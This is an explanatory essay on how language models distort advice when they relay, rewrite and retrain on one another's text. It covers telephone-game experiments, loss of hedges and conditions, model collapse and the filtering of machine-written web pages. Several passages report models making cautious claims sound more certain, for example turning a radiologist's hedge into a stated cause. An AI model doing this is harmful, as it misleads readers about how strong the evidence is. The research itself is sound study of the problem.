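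The request to shorten the stories may also have caused the biases, since it forced ChatGPT to leave things out. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think it unlikely that the wording alone produced them, but did not try other prompts. Breithaupt and colleagues did not ask for a shorter text, and ChatGPT still shortened their stories more than people did in the first retelling. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024), by contrast, a chain of 15 models that had to paraphrase messages tended to make them longer. The biases might therefore be weaker when a model does not have to leave anything out. The product task had a different prompt, so the request to shorten cannot explain its results, but choosing "the most important" items for a buyer may itself favour warnings.

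The number of stories is a more basic problem than the number of chains. *The sky is falling* (Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, 2017), the human study that the flight story came from, used 92 chains of four people. Five chains were probably enough for ChatGPT, since it gave similar answers each time. But the small p-values mean only that the same model would probably treat the same story in the same way again. Three of the five experiments used a single story each, so each result could reflect its story's plot. Acerbi's earlier method of changing one detail and leaving the rest alone would help, especially with dozens of stories, because each detail would play the same part in the plot in both versions.

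### Evidence from later models

Nobody seems to have repeated the five experiments on a later model, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield were still presenting the 2023 results at a conference in July 2025. They had expected the biases to persist because developers would see little harm in most of them and have no reason to train them out. Their reasoning is plausible for warnings about products, which developers may even want to encourage.

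The closest later evidence is mixed. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested four models on Amazon reviews and found that the most common change in tone was from a positive review to a neutral summary. This happened with 6% to 7% of reviews for GPT-3.5-turbo and Meta's Llama models, and 21% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. This fits a tendency to lose positive details, but the summaries became neutral rather than negative. When reviews are as flattering as those of the Atkins diet, a neutral summary might be more accurate.

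Other work suggests that models' biases can differ from people's. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites an experiment in which models had a strong bias towards factual information, unlike the human pattern. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists checked models' summaries of life-story interviews and found that the summaries of one interview consistently left out the death of the speaker's brother. If models always favoured negative and social information, they should have kept that detail.

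## Long chains of models passing text to one another

ChatGPT retold the five stories in chains of only a few steps, but changes too small to notice in one rewriting can add up over fifty. This matters outside the laboratory because one model may condense a news report, another may rewrite it and a third may adapt it for a new audience before anyone reads it. The models in the chains below rewrite one another's text but do not train on it, so only the text changes from step to step.

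### Finding an attractor with a straight line

Jérémy Perez, Grgur Kovač and colleagues ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps for *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, first posted in 2024. They used six models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The 20 starting texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. At every step, the model received the previous output with an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. They ran each combination of model, instruction and starting text five times.

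Automatic tools scored every text on four properties. Toxicity, the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful, runs from 0 to 1, and positivity runs from −1 to 1. Difficulty is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters.

To locate the attractor for a property, Perez and colleagues fitted the straight line that best predicted a text's value after 50 steps from its value at the start:

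final value = I + s × initial value.

Here I is the line's intercept and s is its slope. If s is 0, the predicted final value is the same whatever a text's initial value, and if s is 1 and I is 0, texts on average keep their initial value. The researchers then assumed that another 50 steps would follow the same line. The attractor is the value that the line maps onto itself, so it satisfies x = I + s × x and equals I/(1 − s). Its strength is 1 − s, the share of the distance to the attractor that a text covers in 50 steps.

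Suppose that for positivity I = 0.3 and s = 0.4. The attractor is at 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and its strength is 0.6. After 50 steps, a cheerful text that starts at 0.9 reaches 0.66, and a flatter one that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.34. Another 50 steps would bring them to about 0.56 and 0.44. The two-version calculation for human retelling has the same form, with I = 0.2 and s = 0.75 for a single retelling.

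An attractor calculated this way is a forecast, and texts may not end up there. With both Llama models, positivity scores gathered around two separate values. If half the chains ended at 0.9 and half at −0.5, regardless of where they started, the line would be flat. The formula would then give an attractor of full strength at 0.2, even though no text ended there.

Chains may also stop moving before they reach the forecast value. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated rephrasing sometimes settled into a small set of recurring sentences and sometimes kept producing new ones, depending partly on the temperature and the first sentence. A chain that starts repeating itself at 0.66 will not go on to 0.5. Perez and colleagues did check their method by comparing attractors estimated from the first ten steps with the results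 after 50 steps. They judged the match good, but only by eye.

### Freer instructions and stronger attractors

Attractors were strongest when models were told to continue a text and weakest when they were told to rephrase it. Continuing a text allows more freedom, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, so Perez and colleagues also asked one Llama model to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again strengthened the attractors for every property except length.

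Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and soon fell almost to zero. In one example, GPT-3.5 started from a furious message in which a Vietnam veteran called a former friend ignorant and arrogant. After 50 rounds of rephrasing, the message had become a restrained note ending the friendship. The note had lost most of the abuse but kept the substance of the complaint, including the false accusation and the missing apology. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, the message had become an essay on the value of genuine relationships, and after 50 continuations it had become a tribute to someone who had died.

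A model's first output was often a poor predictor of its later ones. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than the smaller Llama model at the first step, but after nine steps the Llama model's text was much less toxic. Models also changed texts in different directions. For instance, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten them, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them.

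Perez and colleagues compared two of the models before and after post-training. Post-training lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty, so the texts tended to become shorter and harder to read. It also strengthened the pull on toxicity and weakened the pull on difficulty. But the attractors for toxicity and positivity hardly moved. The tendency towards inoffensive text was therefore already present after pretraining, perhaps because developers had removed abusive pages from the corpus, or because abuse is rare in most kinds of writing, so a model that changes an abusive comment will usually make it milder.

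None of the four scores measures whether a text is correct. "Wait an hour before you swim" and "There is no need to wait before you swim" could score almost the same on length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity. To find out what happens to the content of advice, researchers have to follow individual claims.

### A hundred relays of "the important parts"

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) followed such claims through chains of 100 steps, with 100 runs for each condition. Each step was a new request to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with no memory of earlier steps. The prompt said that the text came from an AI agent and asked the model to "share the important parts" with the next agent. Some loss was inevitable because the model had to choose what was important at every step.

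One starting text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers had listed 26 of its details in advance, and an average of 8.8 survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The article shrank to about 50 words, and because it kept a third of its details in a quarter of its length, it became denser. The city's name survived in every run, and the council's 6–3 vote in 30% of them. Quotations and opinions disappeared early. Hedges, the words that mark a claim as uncertain, had a half-life of one step.

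Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that tentative claims may therefore reach the end of a chain as plain facts. The library article is weak evidence for this. It had only two hedges, one in a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" and one in the mayor's remark about competing priorities. The category of claims that included the mayor's concern vanished as fast as the hedges did, so Gemini may have dropped the opinions along with their hedges. That would make the text less informative, but it wouldn't mislead readers the way removing only the word "likely" would.

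Their experiment on certainty addresses the question more directly. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The texts ranged from one saying that sweeteners "might be considered by some" as substitutes for sugar to one calling doubt "pure delusion". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, their average scores had all moved close to 4.4, and the range had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60.

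The difference between the five more hesitant texts and the five more confident ones fell from 3.06 points to 0.25. The method of Perez and colleagues gives a slope of about 0.08 and an attractor strength of about 0.92, which is very strong.

Moderate confidence improves some texts and distorts others. Suppose the evidence on sweeteners justifies a confidence score of 3. An overconfident text that starts at 7 and ends at 4.4 has moved closer to the evidence, while a careful text that starts at 3 has become too confident. The larger problem is that readers can no longer tell from the wording which source was careful.

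### Whether confidence converges or rises

In other tests, models mostly made text more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A single sentence leaves little to omit, so a model that drops a hedge usually keeps the claim it qualified. In one case, a radiologist had written that lung disease might explain a feature on an X-ray, and Alibaba's Qwen3 stated that the disease was the cause.

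Most of the models raised the certainty of a sentence 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When models paraphrased their own output five times, the scientific sentences changed mainly at the first step, but changes to the radiology sentences accumulated. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one step and 40% after five. Unlike most of the models, Meta's Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it.

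These results may be compatible with the sweetener experiment. If a model usually writes more confidently than a careful scientist, it will mostly make careful writing sound more certain, even though it would also tone down a boast. In line with this, four of the five models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences and weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. But Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the sentences that were already confident, which a pull towards moderate confidence doesn't explain.

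Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to judge which version of a sentence was more certain. People agreed only weakly with one another on these comparisons, and the model matched their average judgement better than a typical person did. Individual judgements are therefore noisy, but noise alone would not favour increases in certainty so consistently.

Certainty also changed more often when the models always chose the most probable word, and most of the additional changes were increases. Choosing words this way can make a slight preference for "is" over "may", or for a folk answer, consistent.

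### Competing views and strong feelings

A text that weighs several options may lose most of them as it is relayed. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed a balanced passage on data privacy that set out three perspectives, and after 100 steps the average number remaining had fallen to 0.91. All the texts initially acknowledged that every approach has drawbacks, but only 59% still did at the end. The researchers counted a perspective as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed some that survived in other words.

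Instructional phrases such as "ensure" and "it is important to" nearly tripled in later versions of the passage, from about 1.1 to 3.1 per 100 words. The original described how people disagree, but many later versions included instructions on what to consider. They still seldom contained arguments for one side, so Gemini made the passage sound more like advice without adding much of a recommendation.

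When a text contained both strong and weak arguments, the strong ones survived better. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this with two debates, one about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and one about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Each text had two arguments that earlier research suggested people would find strong and two they would find weak. At the end of the chain, 25% of the key phrases from the strong arguments remained, compared with 14% from the weak ones. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well.

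When each argument was passed along alone, the strong ones had little or no advantage. In competition, the weak arguments did 15 percentage points worse on average and the strong ones 3, but with only eight arguments, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). In both debates, the strong arguments also came first and third, and the weak ones second and fourth. Shuffling them would have shown whether Gemini favoured arguments for their persuasiveness or their position in the text.

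The study did not measure whether the strong arguments were sounder, and a persuasive argument can be wrong. If the result holds for practical advice, a vivid case for a bad remedy could displace a dull but correct objection.

Strong emotion faded as models passed posts along the chains. In a set of posts about leaving a job, the most excited one, written partly in capitals, fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of intensity, while a moderately emotional post lost less than one point. The kind of emotion often lasted better than its intensity. In another set, anger remained the main emotion in 94% of the angry post's chains, and anxiety in 96% of the anxious post's. Disgust remained the main emotion in only 4% of the disgusted post's chains, and most of the others ended in a hopeful post. When people retold stories, disgusting ones had survived better than milder ones, but those stories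 described disgusting things, while this post expressed moral revulsion.

The anxious post stayed anxious through the chain's 100 steps. It changed most after the chain had ended, when Ghafouri and Ferrara asked Gemini to share the final version with a human reader. Anxiety remained the main emotion in only 27% of the results, and more than half read as hopeful.

### How readers responded

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of content. Some read an original text, and others read a version that had passed through 100 relays and the final step for a human reader. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Only 1% of the second group knew which councilman had opposed the plan. They rated their version as less informative, so they had some sense that it was incomplete.

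Readers, by contrast, found the sweetener texts more credible after relaying. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a hesitant text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for a very confident one. Readers also thought the relayed versions expressed a more appropriate level of confidence. But the researchers had made the originals unusually hesitant or unusually boastful, so almost any editor could have improved them. A comparison with ordinary health articles would be a fairer test.

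Readers' willingness to share the hesitant text rose from 3.19 to 4.20, although they were no more willing to use sweeteners themselves. This suggests that chains of models can make a claim more likely to be shared without adding evidence for it. But the participants only said what they would do, and people often share less than they say they would.

### Vivid content in 2023, calmer text later

In the 2023 experiments, ChatGPT favoured some of the same negative and threatening content that people do. The later chains suggest that models instead pull text towards a calm, fairly confident standard answer. There is similar evidence from people who use models to write. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that extensive use of models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer.

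It would be wrong to conclude that models have replaced one bias with the other, because the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Five stories, 2023 | Perez and colleagues | Ghafouri and Ferrara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | ChatGPT, January 2023 | Six, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
| Task | Shorten a story, or choose what to tell a friend | Rephrase, take inspiration or continue | Share the important parts |
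| Steps | 3 to 5 | 50 | 100 |
| Texts | Stories and product reports with mixed content | Abstracts, news articles and comments | A news article, and texts written to test one quality |
| Measures | Share of each kind of detail kept | Scores for the whole text | Details kept and scores for the whole text |

The difference in measures matters most, because a text can become calmer and still keep every warning. Suppose a reviewer writes, "These shoes are a death trap and I nearly broke my ankle!" A model might turn this into "The strap may cause ankle injuries." Toxicity and emotional intensity would fall, but the number of warnings would stay the same. The veteran's message changed similarly when GPT-3.5 rephrased it.

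Gemini also showed signs of still giving weight to danger. In the debate about the campus speaker, the argument about violence survived slightly better than the one about free speech, and people who read the relayed version rated safety as more important than those who read the original did. This is only one argument in one text, but it fits the view that newer models are more likely to tone down a warning than to drop it. Testing a current model on the product reports from 2023, with both the old prompt and the relay prompt, would separate the effect of newer models from the effect of different instructions.

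### How much the instructions decide

A few words in the prompt can change how faithfully a chain preserves its text. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations with language models, repeated an earlier telephone game in which 15 copies of GPT-3.5 passed on a message. The original prompt told each copy to do so "as accurately as possible". The researchers removed this phrase from one set of 100 chains, and in another set they told each copy to pass on the message "as inaccurately as possible".

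Without the request for accuracy, the meaning drifted from the original significantly faster, at a rate not significantly different from that of the chains told to be inaccurate (p = 0.079). A real difference between these two conditions may exist, but their rates were remarkably close.

*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the accurate chains as an artefact of the prompt and the chains without the phrase as closer to the models' natural behaviour. This is reasonable for simulating human gossip, since nobody tells gossips to be accurate, but less convincing as a description of models, which always act on some instruction. Someone who asks a model to forward medical advice probably wants accuracy, and leaving that out of the prompt doesn't make the model's behaviour more natural.

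The audit also objects to chains in which models only paraphrase a message and have no lasting memory, and it cites the work of Perez and colleagues as an example. These features limit what such chains can reveal about people, who reconstruct what they hear. The objection matters less for automated systems that do pass text from one memoryless request to the next, and the audit exempts studies that make no claim about human society.

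A capable model can pass on almost every fact in a text when the prompt asks for all of it. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote work briefs that each contained twelve invented facts, including deadlines and prohibitions, and had models reissue the complete brief six times. A strong commercial model conveyed at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. It lost none when the prompt also told it to convey every fact and keep names and numbers exactly. A much smaller model kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format.

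The contrast with the library article is large even allowing for chain length, since most of the article's losses came within 20 steps. Much of that loss probably came from the request for "the important parts". Perez and colleagues, however, found that rewording their three instructions made little difference. Together, these results suggest that the task in a prompt matters much more than its wording.

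Even when Belem and colleagues told their models to preserve the certainty of scientific sentences as well as their meaning, around 40% of the rewritten sentences still differed from the original in certainty. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so an average across many sentences would show almost no bias, but a reader of any one sentence would still have a good chance of getting the wrong impression.

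### Advice that loses its conditions

Good advice often depends on conditions. Clearing the smallest debt first may be sensible, but only if the interest rates are similar and the borrower has abandoned earlier repayment plans. A model summarizing this advice might drop the conditions and write, "Clear your smallest debt first." This is the popular rule, even though the source was careful and no model in the chain was biased toward folk advice.

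Small losses at each step would be enough to separate a recommendation from its conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each relay keeps the recommendation with probability 0.98 and each of its two conditions with probability 0.8. After five relays, about 90% of the messages still contain the recommendation. Only about 11% of those contain both conditions, because both have to survive all five relays (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

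Phrases such as "the evidence is weak" would probably disappear early, because hedges were quickly lost from the library article and models often strengthened cautious sentences. The evidence that "only if" would also disappear early is less direct. Zeng's strong model preserved constraints and prohibitions well, but it was asked for the complete brief. An open request to share what matters might produce a very different result.

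The same pull towards moderate confidence could improve folk advice. A claim that a diet guarantees weight loss might become a claim that it can help. But cautious expert advice and bold folk advice would then sound alike, and readers would lose one of the few clues for telling them apart.

Neither Perez and colleagues nor Ghafouri and Ferrara tested folk advice against accurate advice, so their chains cannot show which would survive better. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) notes a similar gap in earlier studies of model chains, which had not measured whether knowledge of a task survived, and tests this using tasks with known rules. Questions about health and money seldom have such clear rules, but researchers could still compare the advice a chain passes on with expert advice.

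Models might correct folk advice as they relay it, since they can often identify a myth when asked about it directly. When Zeng replaced a name in a brief with a wrong one, the error survived three more relays in 83% to 100% of chains. But the names were invented, so no model could have learned the right one in training. Training data probably does include a refutation of a false claim about swimming after lunch, so a model might correct that.

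A suitable experiment would start some chains with the accurate version of a piece of advice and others with the folk version, matched for length, tone and number of conditions. At each step, researchers would record whether the model had changed one version into the other. The two-version calculation requires only these two rates. If models turned accurate advice into folk advice in 2% of relays and folk advice into accurate advice in 6%, the folk version would settle at a quarter of the messages, whatever its initial share.

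## Training new models on text from earlier models

In a relay chain only the text changes, but when a developer trains a new model on text that older models wrote, the model itself can change. Geng and colleagues also draw this distinction. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that children should wait half an hour after lunch before they swim, and the parent pastes the answer into a blog post. A crawler later copies the post into a web archive, and a developer includes it in the pretraining corpus of a new model. The new model becomes slightly more likely to give the same answer, which other people may then publish.

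Adding text from earlier models to a training corpus makes a piece of advice more common there only if that text contains the advice more often than the human text does. If 30% of human passages on a topic give the folk answer and 30% of the models' passages do too, the folk answer's share stays at 30%.

Developers also deliberately train models on synthetic data, meaning text written by a model. They might have a model write thousands of solutions to mathematics problems and keep only those that a program confirms are correct. Nobody checks a blog post this way before a crawler collects it. Chatbots that search the web can also pick up an earlier model's mistake without being trained on it, by reading a page that model wrote.

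### How much of the web models have written

Models now write or edit a substantial part of what crawlers collect. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the Common Crawl archive for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that models had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

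Visokay and colleagues used two detection programs. Open Pangram was trained on labelled examples to recognise machine writing, while Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Both make mistakes. On pages from before 2022, when very few people were publishing machine-written text, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. In tests on text known to come from models, it caught about 73% of the English examples and 36% of those in other languages. The researchers corrected their estimates for these errors, but the corrected figure may still be too low because the two programs tend to miss the same machine-written texts.

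Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) also used Open Pangram, but only on English-language pages and without such a correction. It found strong signs of AI authorship on about 10% of pages in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Visokay and colleagues put the figure for English-only pages at 33%. Missed texts explain little of this gap, since a program that catches 73% of machine-written pages and flags 10% of all pages would imply a true share of about 14%. Much of the rest may come from the teams' different thresholds for counting a page. A page that a person wrote and a model polished may count as machine-edited even though the advice is entirely human.

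Estimates for new pages agree more closely. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, and notes that a study by Dolezal and others, using the Internet Archive, found the same share among newly published websites.

Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, and it was least common on the sites most central to the web's network of links. Jia and colleagues found most of the support for disputed medical claims on commercial health sites and personal blogs. The overlap with .com pages does not show that the machine-written pages support such claims. Dolezal's team found no statistically significant evidence that more AI text makes the internet less accurate, according to the abstract reproduced in DrWeb's Domain's *New Research* (2026).

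The available estimates for sites where people swap advice are older and vary widely. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a study that attributed roughly 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora to language models, but only about 2.5% of Reddit posts up to July 2024.

### When each model learns only from the last

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and later of quality, when developers repeatedly train models on earlier models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought it to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate a continuation of each block. These continuations became the next model's entire training set, and they repeated the process for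 nine generations.

Each model's score was its perplexity on real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning the first model on real articles reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. Training later models on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, so they had lost some of what the first model learnt but were still much better than the untuned model.

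Later generations of models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some text the first model would never have produced. The ninth-generation model, given a passage about medieval church towers, wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repeated phrases did not help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

Part of the lost variety may come from beam search, which the models used to generate text. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, so it disfavors uncommon phrasing. In a second version, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training set, and performance fell only slightly. But they also trained these models for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of keeping human text.

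### Keeping the original text

Releasing a new model does not remove older pages from the web. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacing the training data in each generation with adding to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The models became worse at predicting the original kind of story when the new stories replaced the old ones. If the new stories were added instead, later models did as well as the first model or better.

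A larger training set does not explain the difference. The researchers also replaced all the old stories with a growing number of new ones, and the models still got worse, though more slowly.

They derived a limit on the damage for a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let c be the first model's expected error. After n generations the expected error is

replacing the data: c × n

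keeping all the data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by only 1.55. Accumulation adds less error because the data added in generation i make up only 1/i of the training set at that point. The new random error in those data affects the model in proportion to 1/i, which becomes 1/i² when squared.

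GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in the language experiment, so it shows the value of keeping the starting data, whether or not people wrote them. Average prediction error can hide the loss of uncommon material. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline, but the later models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

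Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. They argue that future models are unlikely to become useless, since developers keep old data and improve their filters. They expect some rare content to disappear, but can't say how much or how soon.

The different definitions explain some apparent contradictions. The survey *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors keep growing from one generation of models to the next. Both results can be right, because a model could fail to benefit from more data without getting steadily worse.

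Later work mostly supports the view that developers can avoid the worst outcomes. *Collapse or Thrive* confirmed that replacing all real data causes collapse in three settings, including fine-tuning language models, and found more evidence that careful use of data can contain the problem. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches a similarly optimistic conclusion for cases where real data make up a shrinking share of the total, but its proof concerns estimates of a bell curve, which is much simpler than a corpus of advice.

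### When rare advice disappears

Suppose that correct but uncommon advice fills 2% of the text on a topic, and that each new model trains on 100 passages drawn at random from the previous model's output and reproduces their proportions. The chance that none of the 100 passages contains the advice is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If that happens, no later model can recover it. The chance that the advice has disappeared rises to about 28% after two generations and to more than half after five.

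In the long run, one answer replaces all the others. The rare advice has a 2% chance of being that answer and otherwise disappears. Shumailov and colleagues give the general rule that an item's chance of replacing the others equals its initial share.

If some of the 100 passages always come from the original human text, where the advice still has its 2% share, a model that has lost the advice can learn it again.

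| Human passages in each 100 | Chance that the next model regains lost advice | Share of models without the advice in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 18% | about 45% |
| 50 | 64% | about 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 13% |

With 10 human passages, a lost piece of advice returns after five or six generations on average. With 50 passages, the models do almost as well as models trained only on human text.

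A hundred passages would be a tiny sample for a popular topic. With 1,000 passages, the chance of losing the advice in one generation is less than one in 500 million. But Dolma has only about 500 documents that take a side on magnet therapy, and many practical questions must have fewer. Under similar assumptions, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that developers could train trillions of models on web-sized samples before a single item replaced all the others, but rare answers to obscure questions could disappear long before then.

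### Why collapse is not the same as amplification

Random sampling does not favour any kind of advice. In the example, the rare advice disappears in most chains and replaces the common advice in a few, so its average share over many chains stays at 2%. If the rare answer is a folk cure and the common one is sound medicine, sampling usually removes the folk cure. Sampling would usually strengthen folk advice only where it was already the common answer.

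Sampling at temperatures below 1 has a more consistent effect, because it increases the majority answer's share with each generation. Suppose one word decides between a folk answer with a 60% share and a correct one with 40%, and each new model learns only from text that the previous one wrote at a temperature of 0.8. The folk answer's share rises to 62% after one generation, 78% after five and 98% after ten. If the folk answer starts at 30%, as it did for the typical disputed medical claim in Dolma, it almost disappears within ten generations.

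Models' own expectations could also pull advice in one direction. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies iterated learning, in which each learner forms a belief from the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next. Each learner starts with a prior, a set of expectations about which beliefs are likely, and updates it with Bayes' rule. If learners choose a belief at random according to its updated probability, how often each belief appears in the chain eventually matches its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

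Suppose each learner initially gives the folk answer a 70% chance of being right, then reads one passage, which expresses the previous learner's belief 80% of the time and the opposite belief otherwise. A passage supporting the folk answer raises the learner's confidence in it to 90%, and a passage opposing it lowers that confidence to 37%. If learners adopt the folk answer with these probabilities, 20% of those who follow a believer will reject it, and 48% of those who follow a rejecter will believe it. The share of learners who believe the folk answer therefore settles at 0.48/(0.48 + 0.20), or about 70%, even if the first learners all reject it.

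The outcome changes if learners always adopt the more probable belief. With passages that are 80% reliable, each learner adopts the answer in its passage, and the share who believe the folk answer settles at 50%. With passages that are 60% reliable, the evidence is too weak to overcome the prior, so every learner believes the folk answer. Griffiths and Kalish found more generally that, under this rule, the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of information learners pass on.

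It is not obvious what counts as a language model's prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains of iterated learning to reveal models' expectations, but warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. If developers fine-tune the same pretrained model for each generation, its expectations include whatever it learnt from human text. These could favour the folk answer on an obscure topic and count against it on a famous one, where refutations are plentiful. A general preference for simple patterns might favour a short rule over advice with several conditions, but nobody seems to have tested this with folk advice.

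People's choices are the most likely source of a consistent push towards folk advice. Users decide which answers to publish, and raters decide which ones a developer rewards. If they prefer short, familiar or confident answers, later models will be trained on more of those answers. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), earlier work proved that retraining a model on outputs that users select makes its output more appealing to them on average, even when developers mix in real data.

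Suppose that 30% of human passages give the folk answer, and users are 1.2 times as likely to publish a model's answer if it is the folk answer rather than the correct one. If each new model learns only from published machine text, the folk answer eventually replaces the correct one. If half of every training set is the original human text, the folk answer's share settles at about 34%. If only a tenth is human text, the share settles at about 66%. Human text therefore limits the amplification but does not prevent it. If users instead preferred the correct answer, the same process would reduce the share of folk advice.

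*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a mixture of preferences can preserve variety. That would help if some people published expert advice and others published folk rules. It would help less in a case like the bloodletting story, because people from many cultures seem to find the same idea appealing.

The nearest direct evidence of amplification concerns social stereotypes. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a small Qwen model on model-written biographies and reported that bias grew. Stereotypes about jobs and gender are very different from advice about swimming and saving, but a similar experiment could count how often each generation of models gives a folk answer.

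### Filtering and checking

One obvious remedy is to remove machine-written text, which is the approach in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025). Its success depends on the detector. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for the human share of what remains:

human share after filtering = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m],

where a is the human share before filtering, f is the fraction of human text that the detector wrongly removes, and m is the fraction of machine text that it misses.

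According to figures from Visokay and colleagues, roughly 67% of English-only pages are human-written, and the detector wrongly flags about 4.5% of those and misses about 27.5% of machine-written pages. Filtering out the flagged pages would raise the human share to about 88%. Outside English, the detector misses almost two-thirds of machine text, so filtering would help much less.

Removing machine-written text from training data does not necessarily reduce folk advice. In Koopman and Zuccon's 2025 study of 50 psychological myths, chatbots accepted far fewer myths than students had in an earlier survey, so pages containing such answers might be more accurate than the human pages around them. But people who publish machine text often want an article on a chosen subject, and models often fail to challenge a false assumption in a request. A seller of magnetic bracelets, for example, would ask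 for a page about their benefits.

Another remedy is to check synthetic text and train only on what passes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked selection worked much better than training on unchecked synthetic text, and in some settings better than training on the full set of human data. Checking requires a reliable checker. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) points out that no one may be able to check everything when different organisations hold separate parts of the data.

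A flawed checker would pass its errors on to later models. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that checking changes where models collapse instead of preventing it, because they drift towards whatever the checker favours. A program can confirm the answer to a sum, but checking advice on debt or diet often requires judgement. A checker that accepts the myth that pupils learn best in their preferred style will approve lesson plans based on it.

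In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on 50,000 passages and compared three ways of selecting from the models' output over ten generations. In each generation, they kept all the new passages, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model rated best. They scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without filtering, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth, and only keeping the best-rated passages sustained the score.

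The larger model checked whether a passage was coherent, kept its meaning when summarised and let a reader extract answers. "Wait half an hour after eating before you swim" would do well on all three checks. The experiment therefore supports filtering as a way to keep text clear and well organised, but it does not show that the remaining text would be accurate.

### False answers that came back through search

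A search engine can return a model's mistake within days, long before anyone trains a new model on it. In 2023 the programmer Tyler Glaiel asked Google whether eggs can melt, and the highlighted answer was yes. We Got This Covered's *Can You Melt Eggs?* traces the claim to an AI-generated answer on Quora.

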